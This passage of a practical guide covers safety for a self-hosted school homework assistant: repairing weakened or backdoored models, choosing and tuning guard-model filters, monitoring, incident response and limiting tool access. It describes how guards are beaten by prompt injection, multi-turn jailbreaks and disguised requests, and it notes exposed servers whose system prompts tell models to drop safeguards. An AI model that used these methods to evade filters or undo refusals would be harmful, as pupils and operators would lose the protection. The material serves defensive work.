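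The scores are uncertain. The three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them, and using only one judge could turn the small models' gain on harmful requests into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the adapter. Han and Takahashi warn that others could misuse the same directions to weaken refusals, so a company that makes such a file should control who can copy it.

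Another option is to leave the weights unchanged. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small separate network that reads the fine-tuned model's internal activity and sends harmful prompts to a refusal. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1% on every fine-tuned version held back for testing, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. The protection disappears if someone copies the model without the network, because the weights themselves are still damaged.

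### Models that someone compromised on purpose

Deliberate damage looks easy to reverse in *Safety at One Shot*, but *The Art of (Mis)alignment* reports much less success. Its researchers used six training methods to make models answer unsafe questions, then tried to repair Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with the same six methods. The repairs used 500 or 950 examples from two public safety datasets, and the researchers tested the repaired models on 1,900 unsafe questions.

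Some combinations recovered only partly. As released, Llama gave unsafe answers to 35% of the questions, and this rose to between 68% and 76% after training with LoRA or either of two variants. With the smaller dataset, LoRA and three related methods lowered those figures by at most 20 percentage points, which left the models well short of their original safety. The larger dataset, which covered more kinds of harm, worked better.

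The most effective repair overall was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. But it worked less well on Llama models compromised with LoRA or its compressed variant, and it reduced Llama's general ability. Other methods could also reduce ability. In one case, repairing Llama with LoRA cut its average ability score from 77.5 to 55.8, and the researchers suspect the model had become worse at following instructions.

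The two papers used different data and tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Safety at One Shot* trained on a plain refusal and tested on openly harmful requests, of which the original Llama answered only 1.5%. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* used preference datasets that often show only that one answer is less harmful than another, and its test includes questions about legal, financial and medical advice. A recipient who doesn't know how someone altered a model, or which subjects the alteration affected, should plan for the less favourable result.

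Repeated repair does not solve the problem. The researchers compromised and repaired Llama five times in a row, and the repaired versions tended to become less safe with each round, while general ability declined modestly. Each repair adds a new change on top of the old one, which stays in the weights.

Repairing a model that is still safe can make it less safe. Most attempts to compromise Gemma 2 failed, and three of the six repair methods then made those still-safe versions give more unsafe answers. The homework company should not repair a model that passes its tests.

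Repair may also fail to remove some hidden triggers. *Safety at One Shot* repaired a Llama model trained to drop its refusals when a trigger appeared, and the attack success rate with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0%. But a model with a different kind of backdoor, such as one that leaks credentials through a tool call, might misbehave without ever receiving a request it ought to refuse, so training on refusals gives little reason to expect that the behaviour will go away.

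### When to start again from the original release

The quick repairs work because a developer has already taught the model to refuse. A base model has no such behaviour to restore. Its recipient has to teach it how to hold a conversation, which requests to decline, and how to answer harmless questions on the same subjects, and ten refusals are too few to cover all of this. Q-realign and the Safety Direction Adapter both learn from an aligned original, so they cannot be used if nobody has made one.

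DeepSeek has documented no safety training for the small reasoning models distilled from R1, so they are closer to a model that never had safety training than to a chat model whose safety training was damaged. A company that finds weak refusals in one of them should compare it with the released version before looking for damage from its own fine-tuning.

If a model that once refused reliably has also lost much of its ability, starting again is better. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left one of Guo and colleagues' Llama versions with a general-knowledge score of 27.6%. Fifty safety examples restored its refusals but raised that score only to 28.1%, so the company would still have a model that answered harmless requests poorly.

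Starting again is also better when the company cannot trace the model's history or suspects deliberate tampering. The original release is free to download, and the company can check it against the developer's hashes. If the damage came from the company's own fine-tuning, the company has the training data and can repeat the fine-tuning with LoRA and some safety examples mixed in. Retraining on a few thousand essays may take no longer than testing several repairs.

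Repairing a model makes more sense when the recipient cannot repeat the useful training. For example, someone else may have fine-tuned the model on private medical notes or spent months teaching it a neglected language. If the model's origin is clear and its abilities are intact, a short repair could preserve that work.

### Two re-alignments of DeepSeek-R1

Recipients of R1 have published their own safer versions, and two of these show how much more work it takes to change a model's behaviour broadly. In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of the full R1 trained further to answer questions on subjects that R1 avoided, many of them politically sensitive in China, and to produce less harmful content. According to its model card, the training data included about 350,000 multilingual examples on the avoided subjects and 110,000 safety examples from Tülu 3, a public dataset from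 the Allen Institute for AI.

Microsoft reported that the new model answered 99.3% of test prompts on those subjects, about the same as R1 1776, an earlier modified version from the search company Perplexity. It also gave fewer harmful answers than either R1 or R1 1776 on HarmBench questions, and had similar general ability to R1. The high answer rate shows that Microsoft reduced one kind of over-refusal, but it gives a school little evidence of how the model treats a harmless question about drugs or self-harm.

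Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made RealSafe-R1 from the smaller distilled models instead of R1 itself. They had R1 write 15,000 examples in which it reasons about a harmful request and then refuses it. Because R1 wrote them, the examples resemble the text the distilled models originally learned from. The researchers credit this similarity with preserving the models' ability to reason. The new versions resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks better but also refused more harmless questions.

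The MAI-DS-R1 and RealSafe-R1 projects did not change R1 for anyone who runs DeepSeek's own weights. Recipients of either modified version still need to test it as they would any other derivative.

### Choosing between repair and replacement

The homework company can decide in this order:

1. Run the same safety and ability tests on the original release and the weakened model. If the original fails too, choose a different model or plan for full safety training.
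2. If the weakened model came from an unknown source, or someone may have compromised it on purpose, discard it and return to the original.
3. If it has lost ability that the helper needs, return to the original and fine-tune more gently.
4. If the company has the training data and can afford to repeat the fine-tuning, do so with safety examples mixed in.
5. Otherwise, save a copy of the weakened model and try the repair in the table that best fits the situation.
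6. Run the full test suite on the result, including fresh prompts, harmless look-alikes and the task itself.

| Situation | Repair to try first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model with weaker refusals but intact ability | Short safety training | 10 to 50 refusals, plus harmless look-alikes with helpful answers |
| The company plans to compress the model to eight bits | Q-realign | The aligned original, with harmful and harmless prompts |
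| The model refuses direct requests but continues harmful text | Targeted completion training | The aligned original, its base model and harmful examples |
| Several models share one original | Weight arithmetic or the Safety Direction Adapter | An unaligned copy for the first, or several thousand prompts for the second |

If the first repair fails, the company should go back to the saved copy before trying another, so that the side effects of the two repairs don't accumulate. After a second failure, it is probably better to start from the original release, even if the helper loses some of what it had learned about marking essays.

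## Adding filters for requests and answers

Even after a successful repair, the homework helper will answer some harmful requests, because pupils will try wordings that no test covered. Filters give the company another chance to stop those exchanges. When DeepSeek ran R1 with its two-stage filtering, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 4.3% of the time, compared with 85.9% without it. A recipient has to add the filters itself, but it can download guard models for free and run them on its own servers.

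### Writing the policy

The company should first write a policy defining which messages break its rules. Some guard models take this policy as input along with each message. Others are trained on a fixed set of categories, and the company needs the policy to check whether those categories match its rules.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open safety-tools group ROOST, recommends a policy with four parts. For self-harm, the helper's policy might look like this:

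| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 for a violation, 0 for allowed content, and 2 if a person should look at the message |
| Definitions | Self-harm includes suicide, self-injury and disordered eating |
| Criteria | Encouragement and methods are violations. Factual and literary discussion is allowed. Signs that a pupil is in danger need a person |
| Examples | "Why does Ophelia drown?" (0), "Tell me why I should stop eating" (1), "I can't do this essay, I don't want to be here any more" (2) |

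The examples should be close to the boundary, where they help the model most. OpenAI's early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length for a policy, though the model can handle about 10,000. The guide advises against vague words such as "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Putting several policies in one prompt reduced accuracy slightly, so the company might check for self-harm and bullying separately if it can afford to. It could also adapt the ready-made policies for teenage users in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

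### Checking requests, answers or both

A filter on requests can stop a harmful exchange before the model writes anything, but requests are often ambiguous. If a pupil asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a request filter may block the question, while an answer filter would let a sensible warning through. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for Meta's latest guard model, reports that in some internal tests, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but also raised refusals more.

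An answer filter can also catch requests that a pupil has disguised, because the answer may still be in plain language. The company should give the guard the earlier messages too, because a question like "And how much would it take?" is unclear without them.

A guard may be much better at checking requests than answers, or the reverse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison by the makers of a competing guard, found that Llama Guard 4 missed 16% of harmful requests that the researchers had altered to evade detection, but 69% of harmful answers. Llama Guard 4 also wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless requests, compared with 5% of the harmless answers. The company therefore has to test a guard separately on requests and on answers.

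If the guard checks only finished answers, the pupil has to wait for the whole answer. The guard can instead check the answer while the model is writing it. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard that gives a new verdict after every token, based on all the text so far. The service can then cut off an answer in mid-sentence, but it cannot take back the words already on the pupil's screen. A simpler compromise is to hold back each sentence or paragraph until the guard has passed it. The homework helper's answers are fairly short, so the company could reasonably check them whole.

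### Keyword rules, guard models and reasoning models

Keyword rules are the cheapest filter and add almost no delay. They work well for things with a fixed form, such as a banned web address, but badly when meaning depends on context. For example, a rule against the word "kill" would flag an essay on *Macbeth* but miss a threat written in slang.

A small guard model learns from labelled examples and can take context into account. It is also fast enough for a live service. In the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison, the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a median delay of about 21 milliseconds, compared with about 63 for the eight-billion-parameter version and 86 for Llama Guard 4. Most of these models have a fixed list of harms, so a company that disagrees with the list has to retrain the model or choose another.

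OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented versions of gpt-oss that take a different approach. They read a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. The company can change a rule by editing a sentence, and its staff can read the reasoning behind a decision, though as with gpt-oss, that reasoning can contain invented material. The models also have no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) points out, so the company has to write one before it can use them.

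Reasoning makes a filter slower. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting and 146 at its lowest. At 100 tokens a second, a pupil would wait almost 18 seconds at the highest setting and about 1.5 seconds at the lowest. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

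Some newer guards combine features of both types. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and answers with a single token. IBM's Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria and can either reason first or answer immediately. IBM says custom criteria need testing and recommends a much smaller model for services that must respond quickly.

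| Guard | Parameters | What it checks for | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 14 fixed categories | English and seven others | Llama 4 licence |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Fixed categories | 119 | Apache 2.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Four fixed categories | English | Gemma licence |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | Built-in or custom criteria | English | Apache 2.0 |
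| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | A written question | 12 | Apache 2.0 |
| Iris Content Guard | 28.7 billion, of which 3.2 billion work on each token | 14 fixed categories | English | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 or 117 billion | A written policy | OpenAI gives no classification results by language | Apache 2.0 |

The details on Qwen3Guard come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on ShieldGemma's text models from AIKosh's *ShieldGemma-9b* (2025), and on Granite Guardian from Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*. Google DeepMind also offers *ShieldGemma 2* for images. A company would need an image filter if pupils could upload photographs.

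Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. Meta's licence requires products built with its model to display "Built with Llama", and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Neither condition would be much of a burden for the homework company, so accuracy and language coverage should matter more in its choice.

### Why most flags are wrong

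Suppose the helper receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the company's 2,088 daily flags would be correct.

As with the judge models used in testing, false alarms outnumber true flags because harmful messages are rare. If the company blocks every flagged message, about one harmless request in 50 will fail, and the people who notice will probably be pupils studying wars, drugs or reproduction.

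Guard models' usual benchmark score hides the problem. The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are right, with recall *R*, the share of harmful items that the guard catches:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

On a benchmark where half of the items are harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 94%. On the helper's traffic, its F1 score is 8%, only because a smaller proportion of the messages are harmful. The company should look for a guard's recall and false-alarm rate, and treat an F1 score without them as a rough guide at best.

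### Setting a threshold

Many guards give each message a score between 0 and 1, and the recipient chooses the threshold above which the guard flags a message. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues, who work for the AI company Reflection, compared guards with each one's threshold set to flag no more than 5% of harmless items. The table shows how much harm each model caught at that setting, and how much computation it needed compared with Reflection's own model, Iris Content Guard.

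| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Computation per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, high reasoning | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 45.2% | 65.6% | 2.8 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 70.6% | 57.2% | 13.0 |

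Ovalle and colleagues prompted the last model, a general-purpose one, with the policy. It caught more harm with less reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, it caught only 66.1% of harmful requests and 39.5% of harmful answers.

Reasoning models do poorly under a strict limit on how many harmless requests they may flag, because their scores cluster near 0 or 1. At their default settings, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Iris Content Guard had almost the same F1 score on requests. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged 8.6% of harmless requests, so Ovalle and colleagues had to raise its threshold to meet the 5% limit. Many correct flags scored no higher than the false ones, so raising the threshold discarded both. At the higher threshold, the model caught 46.6% of harmful requests.

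Reflection has a stake in these results. It based the test on the policy it had trained its guard to apply, while Qwen3Guard had to use its own policy. Language models, not people, labelled the answers. Iris Content Guard lost its lead on four public benchmarks of requests with their original labels, where its average F1 score was 81.6% and Shieldstral's was 81.9%. The method is still useful because the company can repeat the comparison with its own messages.

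Relaxing the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10% raised the share of harmful requests that Iris Content Guard caught from 78.6% to 88.6%. At those rates, the helper's filter would catch ten more harmful requests a day and raise about 5,000 more false alarms. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Reflection's harmless items included deliberately borderline ones. The company has to check this by running the guard on its own traffic for a week or two without blocking anything.

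If people label 1,000 ordinary messages as harmless and the guard flags 20 of them, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Harmful messages are too rare to collect this way, so the company can use prompts from its test suite instead. If the guard catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate on prompts like those is roughly 83% to 94%.

The company can also set a different threshold for each kind of harm. Missing a message about self-harm is much worse than missing an insult, so the company might accept more false alarms on self-harm and respond gently to the flagged messages.

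### Adding a second check

A second, more careful check on the flagged messages can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 86 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 1,998 false ones remain. Of the roughly 185 flags left, 46% are right.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | |
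| Flagged by the first filter | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 | 4% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 185 | 46% |

At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 70 hours a day to check 2,088 flags and about six hours a day to check 185.

OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has its internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, examine it. In some of its launches up to October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation. If the homework company had gpt-oss-safeguard examine only the 2,088 messages flagged each day, the model would write about 3.7 million tokens a day at 1,758 tokens per message, compared with 176 million for all the requests.

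The figure of 185 holds only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's, and often they are not. The first filter's false alarms are harmless messages that look harmful, such as a question about gas attacks in the First World War, and a second model is likely to have trouble classifying the same messages. If the second model kept half of the false alarms instead of 5%, the company would have about 1,085 flags, and only 8% of them would be correct.

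Guards also share some training data. *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, among the training data for ShieldGemma and several versions of Llama Guard, and IBM used samples from it to train Granite Guardian. Any gap or odd label in that collection could affect all of these guards.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides direct evidence that guard models share mistakes. It tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, and on 291 of the prompts at least seven models were wrong. If the errors were independent, there would have been only about 140 such prompts, given each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts.

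The company can measure the effect by labelling a few hundred messages the first filter flagged and running the second check on those instead of on ordinary messages. It can also choose a second check that works differently from the first, such as a reasoning model whose policy includes examples of the first filter's mistakes.

A second check of this kind can't recover the ten harmful requests that the first filter missed, because it never receives them. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold. If it caught 97% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones, the same second check would leave about 490 flags, but they would include 92 harmful requests instead of 86.

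### What happens after a flag

Blocking is only one possible response, and sometimes it is the wrong one. A pupil who mentions suicide and gets an error message may not try again. The company could use responses like these:

| What the filters found | Response |
|---|---|
| A clearly harmful request | A short fixed reply, without sending the request to the model |
| A harmful answer to an ordinary question | Discard the answer, generate another with stricter instructions, and check that one too |
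| Signs that a pupil may be in danger | A supportive message with details of where to get help, and an alert to a trained person |
| A borderline case | Answer normally and save the exchange for review |

Qwen3Guard can label content safe, unsafe or, in borderline cases, controversial. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, leaves each recipient to decide whether controversial content counts as a violation. On Reflection's test, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless requests when controversial content counted as unsafe, and 5.9% when it did not.

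The slower second check doesn't have to delay every answer. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the user is reading the answer, and steps in if it finds a problem. This would suit mild insults better than instructions for self-harm, which may do damage even if shown for only a few seconds.

The company also has to decide what its software does when the guard fails to give a readable verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Qwen3Guard* describes a tool that blocks the message in that case. Blocking is safer for a school, but a fault in the guard would then stop the whole service.

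Unreadable verdicts can be harmful. Young found that two guards sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. The company's software should accept only the labels it expects and never show a guard's text to pupils.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Young, a university researcher, provided a useful check on the vendors by testing guards from several companies on 145 new prompts and 1,300 from public collections. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. The guard may have learned what public benchmarks look like, or its training data may even have included some of their prompts.

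The headline comparison exaggerates the effect for some models. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score lower on the new set even if it detected harm equally well. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, yet Young's figures imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harm, as the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from about 90% to roughly a third.

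Some of the new prompts are also debatable. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access a firm's vendor database. Young counts this as an attack, but a real vendor might ask the same thing, and a guard with no other information could reasonably let it pass. The company needs to write its own new prompts, based on what its pupils might say.

Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts, nearly all of them ordinary conversations. At that rate, the helper would produce almost 8,800 false alarms a day. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged only 2.7%, but it caught just 21.8% of the harmful prompts. The 90% and 2% in the worked example are therefore a good result for an open guard, so a company should not assume that its filter will match them.

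A guard model's size is a poor guide to its quality. The two-billion-parameter ShieldGemma was more accurate than the nine-billion version (62.4% against 54.7%), although its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how the prompt around the message was worded. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that cutting a Granite Guardian model from eight to five billion parameters made it 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy. In Young's test, the five-billion model scored 55.5% and an eight-billion model from the next version scored 81.0%. The newer version may explain part of the gap, but the result is a good reason to test a smaller guard before relying on it.

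Vendors can also get very different scores for the same guard. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports an F1 score of 87.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the requests in WildGuardTest, a public benchmark. Ovalle and colleagues at Reflection measured 73.2% on the same benchmark. Both tests used the high reasoning setting, but the two companies probably gave the guard different policies, and Reflection's policy disagreed with some of the benchmark's labels. The score of a guard that follows a written policy depends on how well that policy matches the benchmark's labels.

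### Other languages

According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, the filter caught 69% of harmful answers in English but only 43% on average in seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Spanish. Its false-alarm rate was also lower in those languages, at 3% compared with 11% in English, so lowering the threshold for flagging an answer might recover some of the difference.

Other guards seem to do better. On the multilingual requests in the PolyGuard benchmark, Mistral reports F1 scores of 84.6% for Shieldstral, 84.3% for Qwen3Guard and 83.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, compared with 62.1% for Llama Guard 4. Performance often drops outside English, but not always. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of prompt-injection attempts in English and 53% in Russian, while NVIDIA's guard caught 85% in English and 87% in Russian.

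A guard with a good average score can still hardly work in a particular language. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but its technical report gives a single combined score for 30 of them on one benchmark of requests. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models' general knowledge in 14 languages, not their ability to classify content. The larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, which suggests that it might also misread a policy violation in Yoruba. The company should therefore run its multilingual test messages through the guard as well as the helper.

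### Attackers who adapt

Young sent each guard a fixed set of single messages. A determined attacker can try a message, see whether it gets through and change it, so Young's results probably overstate how well the guards would stop such an attacker. If the guard is an open model, the attacker can also download it and practise on it without the company noticing. The company can make that practice less reliable by keeping its policy and thresholds private.

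Instructions hidden in the text a guard classifies can also mislead it, and Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to this. OpenAI tested whether a user could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models say "access granted" against their instructions. The larger model resisted 72.8% of attempts, about 5 percentage points below the gpt-oss model it came from. The smaller resisted 51.2%, about 13 points below the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the figures are not error rates for classification, but a pupil could try the same trick by telling the guard which label to return.

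Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* reports that attacks on the smaller safeguard model succeeded 17.55% of the time with a single message and 91.84% of the time over several exchanges. Cisco tested the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against, so the results don't measure how often an attacker would get past them when they are used as filters. Cisco also sells a competing filter. The results still support giving a filter the whole conversation and testing it with people who can revise their attempts.

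An attacker has to get past both the assistant and its filters, which is harder than getting past either alone. But the two may share weaknesses. If a company uses gpt-oss as its assistant and gpt-oss-safeguard as its filter, a disguised request that gets past one is more likely to get past the other, because both come from the same original model. Using a filter from another developer would be a sensible precaution.

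### How close open guards come to developers' own

OpenAI has published a comparison of gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner on an internal test in which a model had to classify each item correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of items, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model for 46.3% and the smaller for 43.6%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because a mistake on one policy makes the whole item count as wrong. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

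The gap was very small on public benchmarks. All three models had F1 scores of about 83% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, and Safety Reasoner led by no more than two points on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. OpenAI had therefore released something close to its own reasoning classifier, at least as it stood in October 2025.

OpenAI did not release the rest of its protection, namely its fast first-stage classifiers, its labelled examples and its knowledge of how people misuse its services. OpenAI also ran the comparison itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the internal test. Anthropic's results for Claude cover the model and its filters together. Neither company's figures can be compared with Young's, because the tests used different prompts and definitions of harm.

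### Copies that run without the filter

The company's filters protect only its own service. Anyone else who holds the same weights can simply leave them out.

If the company releases its fine-tuned helper for other schools to use, it should include the policy, the name and version of the guard, the thresholds and the test results. An honest school could then set up the same protection in days instead of months. Someone who wanted the helper without its filters would download the weights and ignore the rest, so the company should test the model without the filters before deciding whether to release it.

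## Operating the system: permissions, monitoring and incidents

Once pupils start using the homework helper, the company has to do the daily work a hosted provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring, red-team testing and policy enforcement as jobs for any organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself.

### Servers left open to the internet

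The best evidence of how people run downloaded models comes from a scan for Ollama, a program for running models locally. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China.

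Many of these servers have no password, so a stranger can use the model while the owner pays for the electricity. About 48% advertised tool calling, which might let a stranger reach the owner's files or other software. At least 201 had a standard system prompt instructing the model to drop its safeguards. Compressed four-bit versions made up 72% of all the copies the scan recorded, and in Kadadekar's tests, some four-bit versions refused less often than the originals.

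The total overstates how many servers were open at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. A server on a home connection could also be counted several times if its address changed. The scan recorded what servers advertised, which doesn't prove that a stranger could use it. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reported an earlier, smaller scan that found about 10,600 exposed servers, 1,500 of which answered at least one of two test prompts. Neither scan could detect servers that their owners had secured, so the results don't show what share of self-hosted models is exposed.

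### Accounts and rate limits

The homework company can avoid this mistake by keeping the model on a private network, where only its own application can send requests. It should then try to reach the model from an outside connection, and try again after every network change. Pupils would sign in through their school accounts. Staff who can replace the weights or switch off a filter need separate accounts with stronger checks, because a few minutes of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

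Rate limits make persistent jailbreaking harder. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, pausing an account after five refused or blocked requests cuts a pupil's chance of success from about 63% over 100 attempts to about 5%. A class of 30 pupils could still make 150 attempts, so the company should also look for bursts of blocked requests from one school. Some pauses will be mistakes. A pupil writing about genocide might set off five false alarms in an evening, so the pause should be short and a teacher should be able to lift it.

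### Logs and privacy

Without logs, the company can't check what the helper told a pupil or whether other pupils got the same answer. But the logs will contain children's private messages. European data protection law requires the company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to delete the data when that need ends. It gives extra protection to information about health, which a message about self-harm may well contain. The company can meet both needs more easily by keeping different records for different periods:

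| Record | Contents | Possible retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical record of every exchange | Time, coded account number, versions of the model and filters, filter scores, tool calls | 12 months |
| Text of ordinary conversations | Messages and answers | 30 days |
| Text of flagged or reported conversations | Messages, answers and the reviewer's decision | Until the case closes, then a fixed period |

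These retention periods are examples, and the company should settle its own with a privacy lawyer before launch. It should store the list that links account numbers to names separately from the conversations, let only trained reviewers open conversations, and record each time they do. Storage costs are no reason to keep less, since 100,000 exchanges a day at about five kilobytes each would take up 15 gigabytes in a month.

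### Finding what the filters miss

Reviewing flagged messages can't reveal harm the filters missed. In the earlier example, the first filter missed ten harmful requests a day among nearly 98,000 unflagged messages. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen unflagged messages a day would find a missed request about once every 98 days.

User reports are a better source. A "report this answer" button should attach the exchange automatically, so a pupil doesn't have to describe or copy something upsetting. Teachers and parents need a way to report too, since a pupil who likes a harmful answer is unlikely to complain. When a failure is confirmed, the company can also search its recent logs for similar wording.

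Filters can break without producing an error message. To catch this, the company can send a few known harmful test messages through the live system every hour and alert an engineer if one gets through. A sudden fall in the daily number of flags is also worth checking, because a faulty filter is a more likely cause than an improvement in pupils' behaviour.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose a parent reports that the helper encouraged a child to skip meals. The company could respond in this order:

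1. Have a trained person contact the family and school, and save the conversation before the log expires.
2. Limit further harm, for example by blocking all answers about dieting or closing the helper.
3. Search the logs for other pupils who received similar advice.
4. Repeat the request on the model alone, on the full system and on earlier versions to find the cause.
5. Fix the cause, run the full test suite and add the conversation, without personal details, to the private tests.

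If a recent update caused the problem, the company can roll back to the previous version. This requires a saved copy of the whole system, including the weights, chat template, system prompt, guard model, thresholds and serving software. Restoring only the weights could pair them with a template or filter that nobody tested them with. The company should practise and time a rollback before launch.

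A rollback won't help if the flaw was already in the developer's original weights. The company can then add a filter rule or fine-tune against the flaw as a temporary measure, but it may need to replace the model. Keeping a second model that has already passed the tests would shorten the interruption.

### Who needs to know about a flaw

When a flaw is in published weights, other holders have to hear about it and act themselves, so the company should report it to several parties, some of which the law may require it to tell:

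| Who to tell | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The original developer | Confirm the flaw, warn other recipients and correct the next release |
| Whoever fine-tuned or compressed the copy | Repair or withdraw that version |
| The download platform and any hosting companies | Add a warning, or protect customers who use the model through them |
| Schools that use the helper or a copy of it | Switch it off or update it, and check on affected pupils |

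If the flaw would help attackers, the company should first report it privately to those who can fix it. A public record can then reach model holders whom nobody knows how to contact. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on Kimi K2 that names both the model's developer, Moonshot, and the company that ran it, Together AI.

Some holders of a model will never receive the developer's notices. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the exposed servers, which makes their owners harder to trace. To avoid missing notices, the company should subscribe to them and have a named person compare them with its record of downloaded files.

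### Limiting what tools can do

An agent that can use tools can cause harm that a text filter would miss. Suppose the company lets the helper read uploaded worksheets, search the web and send messages to teachers. Under the principle of least privilege, each tool should have only the access its task requires:

| Tool | Limit set by the software | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read a worksheet | Only the file that the pupil has just uploaded | None |
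| Search the web | Approved educational sites | None |
| Save feedback | The pupil's own folder, with earlier versions kept | None |
| Change a mark | Drafts only | Teacher |
| Message a parent | The address in the school's records | Teacher |

The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a rule in its system prompt. Reflection has taken this approach with Beam, an open-weight model it released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office. Beam chooses the products and prices, but the testing company Andon Labs enforces a spending cap outside the model and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Reflection also measures what Beam attempts, since the limits could otherwise hide bad decisions.

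If teachers had to approve every action, they would soon click "yes" without reading. The company should require approval only for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, and show the teacher the exact message and recipient instead of the helper's summary.

### Kimi K3 and a gap in a sandbox

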